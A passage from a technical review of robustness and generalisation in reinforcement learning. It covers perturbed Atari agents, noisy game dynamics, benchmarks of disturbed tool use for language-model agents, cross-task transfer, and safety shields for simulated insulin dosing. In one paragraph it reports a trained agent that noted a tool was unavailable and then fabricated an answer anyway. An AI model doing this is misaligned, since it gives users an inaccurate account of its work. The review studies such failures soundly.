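The natural changes did about as much harm as the computed ones, and more in JamesBond. Korkmaz chose their strength separately for each game, so the table doesn't rank them fairly. But on a measure of visual difference designed to match human judgement, the natural change stayed closer to the original picture than the computed one did in 27 of the 30 comparisons.

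Korkmaz then applied the same changes, at the same strengths, to agents trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL:

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN / RADIAL / ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN / RADIAL / ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.96 / 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Perspective | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
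| Blur | 0.003 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.81 / 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

These figures hardly support Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary training produces more robust agents than adversarial training. The adversarially trained agents did worse in 11 of the 24 comparisons, never by more than 0.04, and the only large differences are in their favour. In BankHeist, a blur that drastically reduced the ordinary agent's performance barely affected SA-DDQN. The comparison could not have shown adversarially trained agents doing much worse than ordinary ones, because the changes already brought the ordinary agents close to the minimum score.

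The real evidence comes from weaker changes. When Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel, the adversarially trained agent collapsed, with an impact close to 1, while the ordinary agent was barely affected. Adversarially trained agents were also more fragile over a wide range of strengths for contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. If they were trained with the usual limit of 1/255, a brightness change of 3.1 on a scale of 255 is about three times that limit, so no guarantee failed. Surprisingly, ordinary agents coped with this change despite having no guarantee at all.

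Korkmaz explains this through spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across the picture. Computed perturbations add fine speckle, which has a high frequency, whereas a brighter screen alters the lowest frequencies. Training that concentrates on one band would then leave the agent more vulnerable in another. Korkmaz's earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), supports this with its finding that the smallest perturbations able to mislead adversarially trained agents lie at lower frequencies than those that mislead ordinary ones. SA-DDQN's resistance to blur also fits, since blur removes fine detail. But compression removes fine detail too, and the adversarially trained agents had no such advantage against it, so frequency can be only part of the explanation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across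 MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) also found that adversarially trained agents remain sensitive to some of the same perturbations as ordinary ones.

### How far the result reaches

In all of these tests the ball, the paddles and the scoring behaved exactly as in training, so the results aren't evidence against RARL or other methods that train on altered dynamics. Like Chen and colleagues' benchmark, though, they weaken general claims of robustness. They are also evidence about generalisation, since a brighter screen is a new context in Kirk and colleagues' sense. Gaining robustness within a small set of pictures seems to have reduced zero-shot generalisation to pictures outside it.

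*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also by Korkmaz, describes the 2023 results more strongly, as demonstrating that certified adversarial training limits generalisation. This claim is too broad, because the evidence covers two training methods and one kind of change, with tabulated comparisons for only two games.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) credits Korkmaz with being the first in reinforcement learning to recognise that limiting how much each pixel can change describes realistic changes poorly. But it also finds that newer defences, which reconstruct the true picture, can undo some of Korkmaz's changes, and that people can see the others. These findings matter less for generalisation than for defending against a hidden attacker, since a screen may become visibly brighter for ordinary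 reasons and the agent should still be able to play.

### Adding noise to the rules of the game

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, left the picture alone and changed the dynamics. They wrote their own versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, on grids small enough for a program to list every state and calculate every transition probability. They then added a random number $\delta$ to each probability, including those that were zero, and rescaled:

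$$P_\delta(s'|s,a)=\frac{|S|\,P(s'|s,a)+\delta_{s'}}{|S|+\sum_{s''}\delta_{s''}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. The program drew new values of $\delta$ before every game, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise). Now and then, PacMan or a ghost would jump to a square that it could not normally reach in one move. A normal distribution also produces negative numbers, which cannot serve as probabilities. If the program replaces negative probabilities with zero, about 4% of moves under low noise and 17% under high noise end in a random state.

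In each noisy game, Bono and colleagues compared a matched agent, trained in that game, with a noise-free agent, trained in the original game. Both used Q-learning or SARSA to update a table with one value for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the scores are averages over 500 agents.

The noise-free agent did better than the matched agent in every PacMan example in the main comparison, at both noise levels and with both algorithms. In Pong and Breakout it did as well or better. The paper reports 60 game variants, including the noise-free originals, but its breakdown implies that only 36 have injected noise. It does not count wins, and it shows the margins as learning curves rather than in a table. The differences are statistically significant ($p<0.001$), but with 500 agents on each side even small differences could be. On one PacMan grid with randomly moving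 ghosts, the noise-free agent finished behind the matched agent.

The effect also appeared with more natural changes. Agents trained with randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained with teleporting ghosts. In Pong, Bono and colleagues varied whether the computer's paddle moved at random or tended to follow the ball. Training on a different version from the one used in testing was again better, but by a smaller margin.

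### Why training without noise can win

As with TRPO on the walker, the matched agents had evidently not found the best policy for their own training environment. The experiment therefore measures how well agents learn, not which environment's best policy is more useful.

The kind of noise matters too. Averaged over the draws, it sends the game to a random state with some probability $\eta$, whatever the agent does. In a game that never ended, the best attainable value of each state would satisfy

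$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\eta)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big]+\gamma\eta\bar V,$$

where $\bar V$ is the average value over all states. The last term is the same for every action. The best policy is therefore the one for the noise-free game with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\eta)$ instead of $\gamma$. Bono and colleagues used $\gamma=0.9$, which would become roughly 0.86 under low noise and 0.75 under high noise. Real games end, so this is only approximate, but it suggests that the matched agent had little to gain from the noise. Each random jump still disturbed its estimates. A heavier robot, by contrast, responds differently to the agent's actions throughout the episode, which gives domain randomisation something useful to train on.

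Bono and colleagues attribute these results to differences in exploration. For each pair of agents, they measured the percentage of state-action combinations that only one of the two had tried. This percentage was higher on average in the games where the matched agent won. *Look Around!* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, states that matched agents won only where they had explored significantly more combinations. In MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, Bono compares this to tennis. A player who has practised only forehands indoors will do badly outdoors if the wind makes backhands necessary. If the same strokes are enough in both places, they are easier to learn indoors, without wind.

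This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is modest. The rank correlation between the difference in exploration and the gap in reward was 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. The published paper defines that gap as the noise-free agent's reward minus the matched agent's. Under that definition, positive correlations would contradict the explanation, but the comparison of averages supports it, so the definition is probably a slip. Nobody varied exploration while keeping the noise fixed, which would be a more direct test.

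### The same pattern in other tasks

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, had already found something similar in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. They trained policies under several levels of random noise, using PPO and Vinitsky and colleagues' method with a population of opponents, and tested each policy at every level. Policies trained without noise were almost always the best. With noisy observations, any noise in training reduced returns to nearly zero. Only with random forces on the pole did training with strong noise help in tests with strong noise, and then only slightly and not enough to match noise-free training at its best. Doubling PPO's training from one to two million steps made the policies trained with noise worse, so PPO didn't simply need more time.

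Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause in the neural network. A network can gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, after which noise in its early experience never averages out. They trained simulated walkers with SAC and, in some runs, reset the networks every 200,000 steps. Resets improved performance on the two harder of three tasks. Their advantage grew with observation noise, as this explanation predicts, but not with action noise, which is mathematically equivalent to a change in dynamics. On the easier task, noise could even help preserve plasticity, and in the hardest settings the main problem was unstable value estimates. Loss of plasticity also can't explain the main PacMan results, because those agents used tables instead of neural networks.

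Noise during training can therefore do harm in more than one way, and how much it does depends on the learning algorithm. *ENVS* (2026) compared training a model to operate a desktop computer with and without interruptions such as pop-ups, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of successful attempts. On 300 interrupted tasks, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 23.7% after training without interruptions and 21.7% after training with them. The model trained by imitation solved 28.3% without and 29.0% with them. The gaps are only six tasks and two tasks, so neither is good evidence that one kind of training environment is better.

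## Tool-using language models trained on disturbed environments

A language model can act as an agent by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, book a flight or run code. Developers often train it with tools that always work, then deploy it with tools that time out, share a name or have misleading descriptions. In experiments from 2026, training on some of these disturbances also helped models handle others. There is less evidence about how well models transfer to a different kind of task. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought small gains on such transfers in one set of experiments and losses in another.

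### A tool call as an action

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) describes tool use as a POMDP. The hidden part of the state includes what the user wants, how each tool works internally and whether its server is running. The agent observes the conversation, the results of earlier calls, and a list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters. Its action is the name of a tool and the arguments for it. The environment then runs the tool, and the reward depends on whether the call was correct. The language model is the policy. It reads the whole history before each action, so it has the memory that many of the simulated robots lacked.

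The benchmark disturbs each part of this process:

| Part | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 4 | Typing errors in the request, or a reworded tool description |
| Actions | 6 | A second tool with the same name but the wrong parameters |
| Rewards | 6 | A rival tool whose name suggests that it is cheap, although its description lists a higher cost |
| Transitions | 6 | The first call returns a time-out or a "too many requests" error |

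Each type corresponds to a fault reported in real software or to a published finding. In one reported case, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent program hung.

The label "rewards" fits these tests only loosely, because the rule for scoring a call stays the same. The user adds a preference, such as for the cheapest option, and the tool descriptions contain the costs. This disturbance is closer to a misleading observation combined with an extra tool. Runtime errors are the only type of disturbance that clearly changes the dynamics.

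Zhou and colleagues took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks and made 3,522 disturbed versions of them. For runtime errors, their program intercepts the agent's first tool call, returns an error instead of a result, and scores what the agent does next. They tested o4-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, and 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Disturbed observations lowered every model's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Confusable tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, runtime errors by about 30 and reward disturbances by about 40.

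Larger models were not reliably more robust. Runtime errors lowered the score of LoopTool, a model trained for tool use, by 30 points at 8 billion parameters and by 40 at 32 billion. Size did help with easily confused tools, where the Qwen3 family's loss fell from 17 points at 8 billion parameters to 10 at 32 billion.

### Three training mixtures

To test whether training could help, Zhou and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, and an existing training recipe, ToolRL. ToolRL uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts at each task and makes the better ones more likely. The reward depends on whether the model chooses the right tool and gives it the right parameters.

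They compared three training sets of about 4,000 tasks each: one clean, one about half disturbed and one fully disturbed. They call training on disturbed tasks domain randomisation, as in robotics. The disturbances included all 16 types that affect observations, actions or rewards, but no runtime errors. Each task was a fixed text with a known correct tool call, so no tools ran during training and none could fail.

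The table gives accuracy on clean tasks and, for each kind of disturbance, the gap between clean and disturbed accuracy. The last column is clean accuracy minus the runtime gap. The bottom row is a model that learned by imitating correct calls instead of from rewards.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Observation gap | Action gap | Reward gap | Runtime gap | Accuracy after runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
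| None (starting model) | 60.8 | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 | 37.1 |
| Clean tasks | 63.8 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Half disturbed | 65.8 | 4.9 | 15.2 | 36.4 | 23.2 | 42.6 |
| All disturbed | 64.3 | 0.9 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Imitation, clean tasks | 59.8 | 1.9 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 | 2.1 |

Fully disturbed training narrowed the reward gap by 11.9 points and the runtime gap by 8.4 points compared with clean training, although training included no runtime errors. The action gap did not change, even though confusable tools made up six of the 16 types in the training data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a 3-billion-parameter model is too small to tell such tools apart, which fits the results for the Qwen3 family, where larger models did better.

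The two reductions are much too large to be explained by the choice of test tasks ($p<0.001$). But only one model was trained on each mixture, so it is unknown how much results would vary between training runs. Zhou and colleagues also report a dose response, with more disturbance in training leading to smaller losses. This holds for the reward gap, but for runtime errors, disturbing half the tasks worked as well as disturbing all of them.

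### Does the agent retry more?

Zhou and colleagues explain the runtime result by a more persistent habit of retrying. They sorted the failures by whether the agent called a tool again or merely wrote something like a suggestion to try later. With six types of error and 199 tasks there were 1,194 trials, so one can also work out the successes:

| After the error | Clean training | All disturbed |
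|---|---|---|
| No further call | 380 | 240 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |

The agent gave up less often, but its further calls were also correct slightly more often, 52% instead of 47%. If the 140 extra calls had succeeded at the old rate, they would have added about 66 successes, but the actual increase was 106. Persistence therefore accounts for perhaps 60% of the improvement, assuming that the extra calls were no harder than the others.

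It is unclear why the agent became more persistent, since no training task rewarded a retry. Disturbed training may have preserved persistence that the starting model already had and that clean training weakened. The starting model's runtime gap was 23.7 points, almost the same as after disturbed training, whereas clean training widened it to 31.5. Clean training also widened the gap in two other starting models, from 20.5 to 37.9 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 17.4 to 29.6 in a Llama model from Meta. In all three, it raised accuracy on clean tasks but lowered accuracy after errors. A model trained to imitate clean examples did far worse, recovering from only 2% of errors.

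Disturbed training may therefore mostly have prevented damage from clean training, which apparently teaches the model that one tool call is enough. Varied tasks may weaken that lesson. Some of the improvement may still be a gain over the starting model, because accuracy after errors ended 4 points higher than that model's, but this difference is small for 199 underlying tasks.

Persistence isn't always desirable, either. The benchmark gives full credit for repeating a call even after a message that the credentials are invalid, though a real second call would probably fail too. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested unrecoverable errors. Their agent, trained with reinforcement learning, often noted that the tool was unavailable and then invented an answer anyway. Every training task had been solvable, so an agent that always answered would have earned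 the same reward as one that answered only when the evidence allowed it. Much the same problem occurs in goal misgeneralisation.

### Help from one disturbance to another

The runtime result is one case of transfer from trained to untrained disturbances. Zhou and colleagues also tested transfer more directly, by training on disturbed observations and actions and testing on reward disturbances. Accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after clean training. A training set of the same size that included reward disturbances raised it to 30.3%. Training without reward disturbances therefore gave only a little over a third of the gain from training with them, so someone who knows which disturbance to expect should still train on it.

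Lv and colleagues found a more specific pattern when they added three disturbances to imitation training: unexpected replies from tools, tasks made unsolvable by a fatal error, and renamed tools. Adding unsolvable tasks raised the agent's rate of correct refusals from 0.2% to 99.2%, while unexpected replies raised it only to 1.7% and renamed tools to 2.1%. Of the three, only unexpected replies did much to help the agent follow an instruction to switch to another tool. There was some transfer, since renaming tools also helped the agent cope when the order in which it had to use them changed. Only the combination of all three worked well on every test.

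One has to measure which disturbances a method helps with, as with the control methods in *RobustRLlib*. Training on confusable tools did not help models handle them, but models trained without runtime errors still got better at handling those errors.

Disturbances can also affect the agent itself. Companies often compress a model before deploying it, for example by deleting parts of the network (pruning) or storing its weights with fewer digits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, found that this can ruin an agent trained by reinforcement. They used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request. Their method, SPrPO, multiplies the signals inside the network by random noise during training, with less noise on the channels where it would do most harm. They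 compared it with training without noise and with equal noise on every channel. The success rates, in per cent, are averages over three runs:

| Change to the trained network | No noise | Equal noise | SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 50.6 | 60.0 |
| Random noise | 18.7 | 17.9 | 30.1 |
| 5% of channels switched off at random | 12.2 | 11.3 | 20.9 |
| 20% of channels pruned | 2.3 | 0.3 | 12.4 |
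| Weights stored in 6 bits | 45.2 | 39.8 | 55.7 |

SPrPO used only one kind of disturbance in training but did better under every kind. Equal noise made the agent slightly worse, even against the random noise it had trained with. PacMan agents likewise did worse after training in noisy games. A version that pushed the network in the most harmful direction did even worse against random noise, at 15.2%. How noise is added during training evidently matters more than whether it is added. But the shop itself never changed, so the experiment can't show whether a network that tolerates damage also copes better with a new environment.

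### From one task to another

All the disturbances in AgentRobustBench leave the agent's job the same, which is to choose the right tool for a request. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo et al., 2026) changed the job by training Qwen models in one of five text environments and testing them in the other four. The environments were WebShop, answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a version of Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026) did the same with a Llama model, using WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated science laboratory (SciWorld).

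The Llama model could hardly do some of these tasks, so Liu and colleagues prepared it in two ways. One version had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. The other first imitated expert demonstrations in the laboratory, along with the model's own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. Averaged over the training environments, the changes in success rate were:

| Starting model | In the training environment | In the other environments |
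|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | +50.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | +41.5 | +3.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion, brief WebShop training | +35.6 | −9.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion, imitation first | +36.3 | −4.4 |

Whether the effect on other environments is positive or negative, it is small compared with the gain in the training environment. But generalisation within one environment was very good. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy WebShop tasks, its success rate on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

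The averages are small, but some individual changes are large. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on SearchQA raised its success on WebShop from 28.6% to 47.1%, probably because both tasks reward good search queries. Training it on BabyAI lowered its WebShop score to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues explain that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, so the agent comes to rely on a list that other environments don't provide. This is plausible, but it should also apply to the 3-billion-parameter model, which gained 13 points on WebShop from the same training.

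The two sets of results also differ on transfer from ALFWorld to WebShop. Training on ALFWorld raised the larger Qwen model's WebShop score by 6 points but lowered the Llama model's by 8 or 19, depending on how it was prepared. The 19-point drop came after the 20 steps on WebShop, so that model may have forgotten what it had just learned.

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training on disturbances can help in a different environment. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant text to the agent's observations, such as a statement that a wall is blue. The task and its dynamics stayed the same. In the other environments, success was higher with the added text in 11 of 15 comparisons and lower in three, with an average gain of 2.8 points. The added text usually reduced the drop in success that training caused in these environments, but did not eliminate it.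 One example of irrelevant text they propose describes a screen in the ALFWorld house that shows a page from WebShop. An agent trained with such text has had some exposure to WebShop, so a better score there would be weaker evidence of generalisation.

Written reasoning sometimes mattered more. After training on ALFWorld, the Llama model that had started with imitation learning solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks if it reasoned step by step during both training and testing. Without that reasoning it solved 1.0%, although it still learned ALFWorld well.

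### When a new domain is easier than an old one

A change of subject is a poor measure of how different two environments are. Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about places in Beijing with 12 tools. The tools look up a name from a phone number, coordinates from a name, and a phone number from coordinates, so the agent often has to chain several calls. They then tested the model in two changed environments. The first had questions and tools about medical services, but each new tool matched an old one and the chains were the same. The second was still about places in Beijing, but the tools worked in the opposite direction, so that a name, for example, now led to a phone number.

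| Training | Original tasks | Medical tasks | Reversed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 91.4% | 87.8% | 43.6% |
| Imitation | 82.3% | 59.2% | 39.7% |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning scored 3.5 points lower on the medical version and nearly 48 points lower on the version with reversed tools. The medical version changes what the agent reads but keeps the dynamics, while the reversed version changes the dynamics. The tool descriptions stated the new order, yet both agents often behaved as if the old one still applied. An agent can therefore perform well in a new domain yet have very poor robustness to changed dynamics in the old one.

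Liu and colleagues' results also show that subject matter is a poor guide to how well training transfers. SciWorld, like ALFWorld, involves finding and handling objects, but the Llama model's SciWorld score fell from 18% to 10% after training on ALFWorld and only to 13% after training on Sokoban.

### Environments that pretraining may have covered

The robots' networks mostly started from random weights, so an environment left out of their training was new to them. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text during pretraining, and that text almost certainly includes explanations of time-outs and advice on when to retry. The runtime errors in AgentRobustBench were therefore "unseen" only in the sense that they were left out of the reinforcement learning. They had probably appeared in earlier training, which would explain how the starting model recovered from 37% of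 them.

Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to models with and without an earlier imitation stage, which included WebShop but not Sokoban. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban, the WebShop score fell only from 38.3% to 34.0% with the imitation stage, but from 34.4% to 15.0% without it. The imitation stage had the opposite effect on Sokoban performance. After reinforcement learning on ALFWorld or WebShop, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to between 9% and 10% with the imitation stage, but stayed at or slightly above 12.5% without it. Someone who tested only the final models might credit or blame reinforcement learning for differences that the imitation stage had caused.

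Liu and colleagues and Xi and colleagues both report the starting model's score in every test environment, which separates what the latest training added from what the model could already do. To find out where that earlier ability came from, researchers also need tests that pretraining is unlikely to have covered. Lv and colleagues replaced the names and phone numbers in their database with random strings, so the agent had to use the tools instead of remembering the answers. The agent could still have learned from pretraining how such tools usually work.

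Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested five models on a game they invented. The agent collects keys on a grid where some squares follow undisclosed rules, the view is noisy and the environment changes partway through. Without training on the game, four of the models succeeded in 22% to 50% of episodes, depending on the model and grid size, and the fifth almost never did. Stronger models are now available. Because the game combines unfamiliar rules with noise and changing dynamics, the scores alone aren't enough to tell how much of the difficulty came from its being new.

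## Safety limits under changed dynamics: the diabetes testbed

Most of the experiments so far scored agents by their reward or by the tasks they completed, not by the harm they did. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning set a separate limit on harm. Their algorithms usually enforce this limit in the training environment, so it may not hold once the dynamics change.

### A budget that must hold everywhere

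The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost $c_t$ for each step and a budget $d$ to the ordinary model. The cost might be 1 for every collision. The task is

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi;P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi;P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c_t\Big]\le d .$$

The budget limits the expected total, so single episodes may exceed it. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, study the robust version, in which the budget must hold for every member of the uncertainty set:

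$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}J(\pi;P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_C(\pi;P)\le d .$$

The environment with the lowest return need not be the one with the highest cost. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 1, and its three policies have these costs on dry tarmac (A), wet tarmac (B) and ice (C):

| Policy | Cost in A | Cost in B | Cost in C | Mean cost | Worst-case return |
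|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The cautious policy has the best worst-case return but exceeds the budget on wet tarmac, perhaps because it brakes so often that other vehicles run into it. The fast policy has the best mean return but exceeds the budget on ice. Only the middle policy stays within the budget everywhere. Picking a policy at random for each delivery doesn't help, because any mixture that includes the fast or the cautious policy has an expected cost above 1 on wet tarmac or on ice.

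If the designer applied the budget to the average cost over the three surfaces, all three policies would pass, and the fast one would win on mean return despite incurring three times the permitted cost on ice. If ice occurred one day in a hundred, the fast policy's average cost would be only 0.03. A budget on the average therefore gives little protection in rare environments.

### One virtual patient in training, nine in the test

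*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests on simulated patients with diabetes whether safety achieved in training carries over to new dynamics. Too much insulin makes a patient's blood glucose dangerously low, and too little leaves it too high. The target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

The simulator uses an established set of equations for how food, insulin and exercise change blood glucose. It has ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, each in three versions: type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes without an insulin pump, and type 2 with one. In type 1 the body makes no insulin, and in type 2 it responds poorly to insulin. Every five minutes the agent receives 14 numbers, including a glucose sensor reading, the amount of insulin still active and the time of the next meal. It can then recommend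 a dose of insulin, some carbohydrate, both or neither. The agent can't observe the context, which is how sensitive the patient is to insulin and how fast they absorb food.

For each age group and type of diabetes, Kwon and colleagues trained a policy on one patient for five million steps, then ran it for a simulated week on the other nine patients in that age group without further training. They did this with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO penalise cost and adjust the penalty during training. CPO uses a local approximation to keep each update within the cost limit, while CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. FOCOPS, CUP and PCPO use other methods to keep updates close to the permitted policies.

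The table gives the percentage of time in the target range and a clinical risk index that penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose:

| Algorithm | Time in range: training patient | New patients | Risk: training patient | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
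| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues count a result as safe if time in range is above 80% and the risk index is below 5. Seven algorithms met both conditions on the training patients, but none did on new patients. For those seven, time in range fell by about 10 percentage points on average, or two and a half hours a day, and the risk index rose by half. PCPO had already failed on the training patients, so its results are not evidence about transfer.

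The loss is large and consistent, but its cause is less clear. Kwon and colleagues argue that training on one patient stops the agent from memorising many patients' characteristics and forces it to learn general dynamics. In the CoinRun experiments, however, agents generalised better when they trained on more levels. The prostate cancer policies, which trained on many simulated patients, also did well on new ones. Nobody trained the diabetes policies on several patients, so the experiment can't show whether the same algorithms would still fail after varied training. The new patients may also be harder to treat. Testing this would require training a policy for each new patient and measuring the transferred policy's regret against it.

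The measurements also differ from the formal problem, because Kwon and colleagues report clinical outcomes instead of the cost that the algorithms had to keep within budget. Most of the agent's reward comes from lowering the same clinical risk that determines the cost, so reward and safety tend to fall together, unlike with the delivery robot. The experiment in effect found an ordinary failure to generalise, although in this setting such a failure can injure someone.

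### What the shield restored

A shield filters the policy's actions before they reach the environment, and it needs no retraining. Kwon and colleagues built one that forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead for the policy's most probable insulin doses, each combined with every possible amount of carbohydrate. If the forecast for an action drops below 80 mg/dL or rises above a limit somewhat under 180, the shield divides the odds of that action by at least about 150. If glucose is already below 60, the shield favours emergency carbohydrate and suppresses insulin. Between 60 and 80 it makes no forecasts, because small forecast errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.

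The forecasting model learns several typical patterns of glucose change and fits a weighted combination of them to the patient's recent record. Kwon and colleagues compared the result with a simpler shield that uses fixed rules, such as stopping insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. These are the results for PPO-Lag on new patients with type 1 diabetes:

| Shield | Time in range (%) | Low-glucose events (%) | High-glucose events (%) | Risk index |
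|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Fixed rules | 73.2 | 3.5 | 14.2 | 9.4 |
| Forecasts | 85.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

The fixed rules prevented most of the low readings but caused many high ones, so the overall risk rose. Forecasting prevented nearly as many low readings without that side effect. With CPO, however, forecasting cut low-glucose events from 12.4% to 5.5%, while the fixed rules cut them to 1.8%. A doctor worried mainly about low glucose might therefore prefer the rules despite their higher overall risk index.

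The paper's headline gain of 13 to 14 points in time in range applies only to CPO and PPO-Lag in type 2 patients with a pump, where CPO reached 95%. Across the seven algorithms that had learned the task, the average gain was 5.2 points for type 1, 8.6 for type 2 with a pump and 4.6 for type 2 without one. In a separate test, in which patients also followed every recommendation, the shield gave the same seven an average gain of 4.7 points, roughly half of what they had lost when the patient changed. The gain fell to 3.4 points when patients ignored half the recommendations.

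In type 2 patients without a pump, the shield made glucose swing more widely with three of the algorithms. The largest gain in that group, 11.8 points with CRPO, has a reported spread of zero on every measure, as if it came from a single run. The shield also did little for PCPO, because the shield can only choose among actions that the policy proposes. Forecasting is also slow. The PPO-Lag tests took 434 seconds with the shield and 11 without. That matters little when the agent makes one decision every five minutes, but it would be a problem for a walking robot.

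### When the forecast or the sensor is wrong

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for the shield. Suppose the forecast overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ at some point in the forecast period with probability at most $\alpha$. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays above $70+\varepsilon$ mg/dL, then true glucose stays above 70 mg/dL with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof subtracts the largest likely error from the lowest forecast value. If the shield's threshold is 80 mg/dL, $\varepsilon$ is 10 mg/dL.

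But nobody measured $\alpha$. Kwon and colleagues chose the margin of 10 because it is about twice the forecasting model's typical error of 4.4. When they tested the model on unseen patients, though, the average error was between 8 and 9 in four of the nine groups and between 13 and 30 in the other five. It was highest for children with type 1 diabetes. These averages include underestimates, which don't threaten the guarantee, but with an average error of 30, overestimates of more than 10 can hardly be rare.

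The guarantee also covers one forecast at a time, and a week contains 2,016 decisions, so even an $\alpha$ of 0.01 would allow about 20 bad forecasts. The shield only makes a suspect action less likely, and if the policy still takes it, the guarantee doesn't apply. The measured improvement is better evidence for the shield than the theorem is. Most of that improvement probably comes from looking ahead, since fitting the weights to each patient reduced the forecast error by only 1 to 10%.

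The forecast also starts from a sensor reading. The simulated sensor can drift by up to 10%, so a true value of 65 may appear as 71.5. This error would defeat the simulator's safeguard, which blocks insulin when the reading is below 70. The weakness is more general. Zuxin Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that an attacker can make a safe policy unsafe by perturbing its observations. Such an attack leaves the dynamics unchanged, so a budget that holds for every $P$ in the uncertainty set does not protect against it.

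### A margin that follows the forecast errors

A fixed margin can be too small for one patient and needlessly large for another. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) adjust the margin based on recent errors. They simulated two small robots that had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in a circle while avoiding hazards. In training, gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and more obstacles.

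Their model predicts the next state as

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t),$$

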